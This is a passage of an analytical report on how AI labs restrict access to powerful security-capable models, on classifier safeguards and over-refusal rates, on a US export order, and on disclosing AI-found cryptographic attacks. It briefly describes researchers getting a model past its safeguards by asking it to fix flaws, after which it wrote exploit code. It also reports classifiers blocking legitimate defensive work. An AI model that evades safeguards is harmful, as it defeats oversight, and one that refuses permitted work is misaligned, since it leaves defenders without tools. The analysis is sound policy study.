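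Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the company interprets it. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that can "significantly help" people make new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic admits that a very literal reading would already include Mythos Preview and many other models, since they make nearly everyone more productive. It decided that the threshold should mean something like constant access to a world-leading expert, found that Mythos Preview fell short, and said it would probably rewrite the policy to match. That reading is sensible, because a threshold that nearly every model crosses is useless. But a company with worse intentions could reinterpret a threshold in the same way to avoid an inconvenient result.

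In the companies' defence, outsiders do some of the testing. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government organisations and other testers before announcing it, and version 3.4 of its policy contains rules for external review of its risk reports. AISI's tests supported the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous. In the two decisions described here, the companies also leaned towards caution in assessing how dangerous the models were. But outside testers only advise the company, which makes the decision itself, and they can examine only what it gives them.

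In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". He also proposed blocking the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. In effect, he was admitting that the present system relies too heavily on each company's goodwill, although Anthropic would be one of the companies best prepared to meet such rules.

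### Tests that no longer measure the danger

A saturated test, one on which models score close to the maximum, is particularly hard to use for judging a model against a threshold. A low score on a good test is evidence that a model is still below the threshold, but laboratories can't tell from a perfect score how far above it the model is.

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic writes that the model had saturated many of its most concrete and objectively scored tests. The company therefore relied more on performance trends, which it calls noisy and backward-looking, and on staff reports, which it calls inherently subjective. It found late in the process that it had been at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. It was less confident than with any earlier model in ruling out that Mythos Preview could dramatically accelerate research.

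OpenAI's new V8 test was a good response to the same problem, because OpenAI can always add more recently disclosed flaws. Finding a real zero-day is even better evidence, but zero-day tests take longer to prepare, and outsiders can't fully check the results while the flaws remain unfixed.

The thresholds are meant to prevent real-world harm, but even a good test measures ability only under particular conditions. The Frontier Model Forum lists as open questions how test scores translate into actual risk and how much evidence should count as crossing a threshold. It also notes that most frameworks focus on novices and contain little about skilled, well-funded attackers, who could do the most damage.

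### Is the danger also an advertisement?

When a company announces that its model is too dangerous for ordinary release, it also tells customers and investors that the model is extremely powerful. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial share offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay. The rise could have had other causes, but public caution evidently didn't frighten investors.

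Secrecy can strengthen the effect. Rumours about broken encryption grew for weeks before Anthropic published its lattice papers. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, argued there was "little reason to keep it secret for so long", since the results had no immediate implications for online security.

A commercial motive doesn't make a laboratory's warning about its model false. Mythos Preview found a real flaw in OpenBSD, and its results in AISI's tests were also real. Holding back a model also costs the company money, at least in the short term, because it can't sell the model widely while competitors catch up. Amodei described the delays to his company's models as costly.

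Critics can reasonably ask for evidence that others can check, such as a repaired flaw or an independent test, before accepting a claim that a model is dangerous. But it would be worse if the suspicion that such claims are marketing discouraged companies from reporting problems at all. Google said nothing about its model's break-ins for four months, until a newspaper asked.

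## Who gets access to such a model, and with what limits?

A laboratory that decides not to release a model in the ordinary way can still let some people use the whole model, or let everyone use part of it. In 2026 Anthropic began with a short list of partners, then sold one model in two versions, and finally invited any security team to apply for vetting. OpenAI and Google set up similar programmes. Companies call this trusted access, because only users they have vetted can use the sensitive abilities.

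### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, to examine compiled programs without their source code, and to do penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

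Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million each if divided equally among the first 50 or so. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. This split is a little odd, since credits pay for finding flaws and the maintainers mainly lacked people to fix them.

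Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They came from more than fifteen countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

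Anthropic wanted to sell models as capable as Mythos Preview to the public once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

### One model in two versions

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* explains that if a classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. The safeguards also redirect some requests about biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

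Anthropic has kept selling its models in such pairs. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Fable 5.1 went on general sale while Mythos 5.1 stayed limited to vetted partners. Anthropic now charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview, so vetting is now probably a bigger obstacle than price for most organisations.

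### How the classifiers sort requests

In early July Anthropic explained how Fable 5's classifiers were meant to treat requests about security:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spreading malware, sabotaging power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
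| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, repairing known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow |

Defenders sometimes need things from the prohibited category, such as when they want to know whether an attacker could evade their antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these requests anyway because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders. In the high-risk category, whether a request is legitimate depends mostly on who is making it and whether they have permission, which a classifier usually can't tell from the text.

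The low-risk category overlaps with what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a set of probably harmless requests that it blocks to be more certain of catching the harmful ones. In an invented example, a model receives 100,000 requests about security, of which 100 are harmful. A lenient classifier stops 90 of the harmful requests and also blocks 1% of the legitimate ones, or about 1,000. A stricter classifier stops 99 and blocks 5% of the legitimate ones, or about 5,000. The stricter classifier stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 4,000 more legitimate ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any of its earlier models.

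A request to find and fix a bug is especially hard to classify. Repairing a known flaw is benign, finding an easy one is low-risk, and finding one that no other model can find is high-risk. But the person asking doesn't know which kind of flaw is in the code, and a classifier can't determine this before the model analyzes the code. The risk level can also change over time, because finding a flaw stops being high-risk once a rival releases a model that can find it.

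Anthropic set a simpler rule for Claude Opus 5 in July. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for flaws, but its classifiers block scans of compiled programs, penetration testing and exploit writing. People who have the source code often own the program, so the rule is a reasonable rough way to tell owners from outsiders. It doesn't work for open-source software, because anyone can download the code.

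### Ability and willingness

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers of the company's trusted-access programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate system that normally screens security requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to find zero-days, build exploit chains and refuse fewer requests.

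The company then measured how often each model would go along with advanced requests, such as building an exploit chain or getting around a login:

| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

This test measures whether a model responds, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-5.6-Cyber is about 60 times better at attacks than Sol. The two are much closer in tests of skill, so Sol, the ordinary model, can do much of this work but is trained not to. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and at finding new zero-days and judging their severity. Sol did better on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, and on a test of finding and reporting flaws, where OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points for writing shorter reports.

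Removing the outside screening raised Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the refusals in this test came from the model's own training. The test consists of advanced requests. Blue is meant for reviewing code, investigating incidents and checking patches, which is how most defenders spend their time, so it can still be useful to them.

Some safeguards leave a model's skill in place, so people could still use it if the safeguard failed. This is true of training a model to refuse and of the classifiers around Fable. With Opus 5, Anthropic tried to limit the skill itself by not training the model on security tasks. That approach is safer, but it also gives vetted defenders a weaker tool.

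### Tiers of vetting

OpenAI checks the identity of Daybreak users, monitors them and makes them sign legal declarations. Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key to log in. OpenAI lets them work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they may not build Daybreak into products for their customers.

Anthropic's equivalent used to offer a single level of access, and only to its Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October it has had three tiers that also include Mythos, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

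| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

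Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and mass destruction of data.

Google's programme is harder to assess. In July it offered a security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners through its repair system CodeMender. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reports that Google had published neither its selection criteria nor a date for general release. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes a newer version, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, as part of the Fairwind Program for selected cloud customers, government agencies and security companies. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, only some participants get the security model.

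A company can also give people a model's results without letting them prompt it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product called Claude Security, which lets business customers scan their code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Security companies are building Mythos into their own products in the same way.

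This is probably the best answer so far to the problem of finding and fixing bugs, because the classifier no longer has to infer the user's intent. Some dual use remains, because an attacker could still take a report on a popular open-source library and write the exploit some other way.

### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Most people never ask about security, so this average is a poor measure of what security workers experience. If 4% of sessions were about security and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the figure would still be below 5%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from several companies' leading models.

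The only direct comparison between the two versions of Anthropic's latest model is on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which models work as agents on scientific research. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

For ordinary coding, Anthropic publishes scores for Fable but not for Mythos. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode with its safeguards on, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Fable is clearly still a capable programmer with the safeguards on, but without a Mythos score, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether they lower its performance. Anthropic's table includes no mathematics benchmark.

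Mathematicians may lose very little. The July lists of blocked activities don't include attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The closest entry is testing protocols such as TLS for research, which is in the low-risk category. If the classifiers follow the lists, someone could probably use Fable to look for another attack like the one on HAWK. That is good for cryptographers, but Anthropic's security safeguards may therefore do little to stop such attacks.

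Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that a classifier added at the end of June flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's categories are also sometimes inconsistent. In July, the company listed taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, but an early October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis for people who haven't been vetted.

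Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. If that reduction applied equally to sessions, fewer than 1% would be affected. This is partly because Opus 5 is worse at writing exploits than Fable 5, so Anthropic can let more requests through.

Some researchers objected more to how Anthropic introduced the limits than to the limits themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Anthropic replied that it was working to reduce false alarms as fast as possible.

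### The American restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

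The government did not publish the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but never one this broad. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It is unclear how a problem with software flaws would meet the law's test, and outsiders can't check the government's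 reasoning without the order's text.

The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic said on 12 June that the researchers had essentially asked the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it, and that the flaws were minor and already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. By then it had tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

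If those tests are right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used any of the other models. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials reasonably took a failure of the safeguards seriously, since Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to sell without them. Still, withdrawing the model from everybody, including the defenders using Mythos 5, was a drastic response to one narrow failure. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that never fail.

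Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Nothing published so far settles whether they were right.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Asokan (2026) reports in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, credited steps Anthropic had taken with the government. According to Cybersecurity News, the company had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The Commerce Department may require licences again if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances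 change.

Anthropic also trained the new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, so the settlement burdens ordinary programmers too.

### Who gets left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, in an industry where success used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. Glasswing is evidence for this. Its first members included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products and had Mythos Preview months before most of their competitors could apply for anything similar.

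The rules have since become more open, at least for defensive work. An independent researcher or open-source maintainer with an ordinary paid subscription can apply for Defense Access by showing identity documents and describing the work. A new $35 million fund provides credits for securing open-source software. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs only one of several credentials, such as having recently been credited with finding a publicly listed flaw. A small firm with none of these credentials can qualify if it is at least a year old and has two certified testers and some evidence of recent work. Individuals can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are, so a lone researcher who wants to write exploits has to join an organisation or use another company's model.

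The objection about allied states is strongest for Specialized Access, where the US government helps review every application. When the government began restoring Mythos 5 in June, some American organisations got it back while foreign partners had to wait. Under the early October version of its rules, Anthropic can also reject applicants for reasons unrelated to their conduct. It considers local laws, whether someone might divert the model's abilities elsewhere, and whether a government could force an organisation to hand over access. These risks are real, but screening for them means that a hospital network in a country the US government distrusts may be refused tools that its attackers can approximate with an open model.

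Anthropic is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, so government ties don't always help an applicant. It also publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, so they can use the criteria to argue their case.

### Can access leak?

Each extra user adds an account that somebody could steal or misuse. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, independent of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. With 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its June expansion, it is about 87%. The expansion therefore addresses the complaint about favouritism but makes a leak more likely. techyes' *Anthropic releases claude fable 5 mythos*, a repost of an article from The Verge, described Glasswing in June as "not entirely watertight", though a passing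 remark is weak evidence.

Many of the rules for vetted users are meant to limit the damage. An API key is a password that lets a program use the model, and anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. Anthropic therefore requires users to replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Organisations in the higher tiers must also run background checks and control the devices their staff use. If they exceed their user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all their workspaces lose the special access until they remove someone.

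A leak of this kind is less serious than the theft of the model itself, because Anthropic can cut off a stolen account as soon as it notices the misuse, but nobody can recall a copied model. Anthropic needs monitoring to notice misuse, so the programme normally requires customers to let it keep their data. Some organisations are exempt and can use even Mythos without Anthropic keeping any of their data. Anthropic plans to let these customers keep the records on their own systems, where automated monitoring can check them, but the service is not yet generally available.

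## Should mathematical results that weaken security be published?

A laboratory can limit who uses its model, but not who uses a theorem it has published. If a model finds a practical attack on the mathematics of encryption, an attacker who reads the paper may not need the model. The laboratory therefore has to decide whether and when to publish such a result, and whom to tell first.

### Coordinated disclosure

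Security researchers have a standard procedure for software flaws, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's makers, gives them time to release a fix, and then publishes the details. A deadline discourages the makers from delaying the fix.

For some of the unrepaired flaws they discussed in April, Carlini and colleagues published only hashes, the document fingerprints described earlier. They promised to release the document behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw. One of these flaws is in a virtual machine monitor, which keeps cloud customers' systems separate on a shared computer. If they had named the program in April, attackers would have known where to look.

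The hashes reveal nothing attackers can use, and they put some pressure on Anthropic to keep its promise, because everyone can see which hashes it hasn't yet explained. But the 135 days start when Anthropic reports the flaw, and outsiders may not know that date.

### Why the procedure suits mathematics poorly

Coordinated disclosure works because somebody can release a fix. PHP's developers needed 71 days for their fix. But if the mathematics of an encryption method fails, everyone who uses the method has to replace it. According to the security company QuSecure, cited by MeriTalk, applications and devices often come with their own cryptography, so an organisation has to update many of them separately.

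US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to replace RSA and similar methods for key agreement in their most important systems, until the end of 2031 to replace them for signatures in those systems, and until 2035 for the rest. A 135-day limit that started on 16 November 2026, when Anthropic first shared its lattice results, would have run out on 31 March 2027, more than three years before the first of these deadlines.

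A much longer deadline wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody else may find the same result. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 3% chance of finding it in any given month. Their chance of finding it would be about 13% over 135 days and 77% over four years, and higher still if their models improved. A laboratory might reasonably hope to keep the result secret long enough to repair software, but not long enough to replace a standard.

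Mathematical results are also harder to check in private than software flaws. A maintainer can confirm a flaw by running an exploit, but experts may need weeks to check a theoretical attack, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

### How the lattice results became public

Anthropic faced this difficulty in November. It sent its findings to several cryptographers on the 16th, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, and gave drafts to the US government before publication. Researchers met at MIT in mid-November for a workshop called "Lattice Frontier", and NPR reports that people in the field learned of the finding afterward.

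The rumours soon spread beyond specialists. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, mentions a *Nature* story of 26 November that speculated about a potentially devastating breakthrough. Aaronson's hint followed on Friday the 27th. Over the weekend, many of the workshop's participants appeared online as members of CIRG, the panel that later assessed the results, and on Sunday an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the panel's website. The Tech Portal reports that Weis then said the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement. By then people were speculating about what the group had formed to review. Knodel finds this somewhat ironic, because cryptographers had formed the group to give calm advice but its appearance made people more nervous.

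On Monday 30 November, two Democratic members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and government officials about whether AI could break encryption. NPR published the first details of the main paper that day, after speaking to three reviewers who asked not to be named. Anthropic released all four papers that night, and CIRG published its assessment the same day.

### Was the secrecy justified?

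Toby Murray objected in The Straits Times that there was little reason for such long secrecy. His objection has some merit, because an attacker could not have used the paper. On 16 November, however, the main evidence that the attack was harmless came from the company that had discovered it. The Lean proof didn't show how much computation the attack would need against real keys, so somebody still had to estimate this, and it was reasonable to let outside cryptographers do so before publication. Knodel also defends waiting, and blames the alarm on the people who speculated.

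Unchecked claims have caused false alarms before. On 31 July 2026, a draft by Daniel Simon, known for early work on quantum computing, described a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely related to the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The security company Keyfactor reports that about two weeks later, three other researchers proved that the argument couldn't lead to an efficient solution. In April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University had posted a similar claim on a public archive. Caute_cautim recalls in the forum post *An inconvenient truth about modern cryptography* that cryptographers spent a week trying to make sense of it. The algorithm contained an error that Chen didn't know how to fix.

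These cases support openness as much as caution, because other researchers could settle the matter quickly once they had the drafts. Anthropic's private review lasted two weeks, about as long as the public examination of Simon's claim. The review let readers see CIRG's estimate on the same day as the papers, but it failed to prevent a panic, if it was meant to.

Nadim Kobeissi, the cryptographer who saw the results early, took it on himself to assure people before publication that the main result didn't affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. Afterwards he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left such reassurance to "random folks like me", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

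Kobeissi's complaint is harder to answer than Murray's. When the rumours reached the press, Anthropic could have said that it had a theoretical result about lattices, that outside experts were checking it, and that the result did not affect RSA. This would not have helped attackers, and the experts could still have finished their work. Some people would have assumed the worst anyway, but they would have had an official statement instead of a link to a nearly empty website.

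### OpenAI's memo

On the evening Anthropic published its papers, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. He named lattice cryptography as one of the areas to avoid, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. Chen told staff to "tread carefully" and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and do more damage than the PHP flaws.

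OpenAI has not stopped all its work on cryptography, although some headlines called the restrictions a ban. Staff may not ask the models cryptographic questions or use them for their own open-ended research in the area. Work on breaking encryption is now "need-to-know", which normally means that only people who need the information for their jobs may see it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* that OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the memo and declined to comment.

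The restriction reduces the number of people who could leak an attack, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves might steal code-breaking algorithms from a laboratory. But OpenAI can't stop others from looking for attacks. As The Free Press Journal notes, the company has released models that anyone can download, and a researcher who uses one to find a weakness can choose whether to report it privately or post it online.

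It is also hard to predict which problems might break cryptography if solved. A rule against working on cryptographic questions would probably not have prevented OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which led to attacks on structured lattices. The memo is also in tension with CIRG's request that laboratories publish their failed attacks, since a laboratory that attempts fewer attacks will have less to report.

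It is unproven that OpenAI had already held back cryptographic results from its October mathematics release, though reports of the memo may lead readers to suspect it. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and released manuscripts on only 372, but the model may have failed to solve the others. The ten results the company presented before Astra's release included one on lattice cryptography, so it had not always avoided the subject. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that the October release made some leading cryptographers worry about what further advances might bring.

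### Discoveries the government won't describe

A harder case for openness arose on 2 December, when the US National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat but didn't name the systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

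Matishak and Martin (2026) say in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the statement referred to Anthropic's lattice papers. The agencies mentioned several companies, and the NSA did not change its advice on the lattice standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) treats the undisclosed findings as separate from the papers. As he understands it, the people who know about the findings have had to promise secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak publicly.

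If the findings do affect systems in use, the case for secrecy is stronger than it was for the lattice papers. But secrecy also does more harm, because the owners of those systems don't know what to replace. The NSA did tell operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used on websites and in cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had weakened these methods, and it had never approved them for such networks. Outsiders can't tell whether the instruction was a discreet warning or routine housekeeping.

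Telling only the government about a weakness is a poor substitute for telling the people who use the encryption. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published one short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. Soghoian says the most useful technical information has come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about.

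Experts told Geller there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

### Which results to publish, and when

Attacks by the best models can build trust in encryption, as Vaikuntanathan argues, but only if laboratories don't hide the successful ones. But publishing a usable attack too early can help criminals. Attackers rushed to exploit the PHP flaws even though a fix was available.

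Open publication clearly suits attacks on schemes that nobody uses yet. After Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, the designers withdrew the scheme from NIST's process, according to Keyfactor. No user had to change anything, and the withdrawal kept a scheme that was weaker than expected from becoming a standard.

The laboratory should also publish theoretical attacks on methods already in use, such as the lattice result, after a short check. Attackers can't run them, and users need years of warning in case someone improves them. The proof should come with an estimate of the computing resources the attack would need at real key sizes, since most readers can't work this out themselves. For programming mistakes in encryption libraries, ordinary coordinated disclosure works well.

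A practical attack on a widely used method would be much harder to handle. The laboratory could first warn the makers of browsers, operating systems and messaging services, then tell everyone to stop using the method, and publish the details later. If the method were RSA, the laboratory could prove that the attack was real by factoring a large public challenge number without revealing how, which might persuade organisations to stop using it sooner.

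But attackers would also learn from the demonstration that a fast method exists and which problem to work on. A government or a large criminal group could easily afford a search like the one that found the HAWK attack. Other models might take much longer to find an attack on RSA, or fail, but the laboratory couldn't count on that. It would have to assume that the method might stay secret for only months, and use that time to move the most important systems off RSA first.
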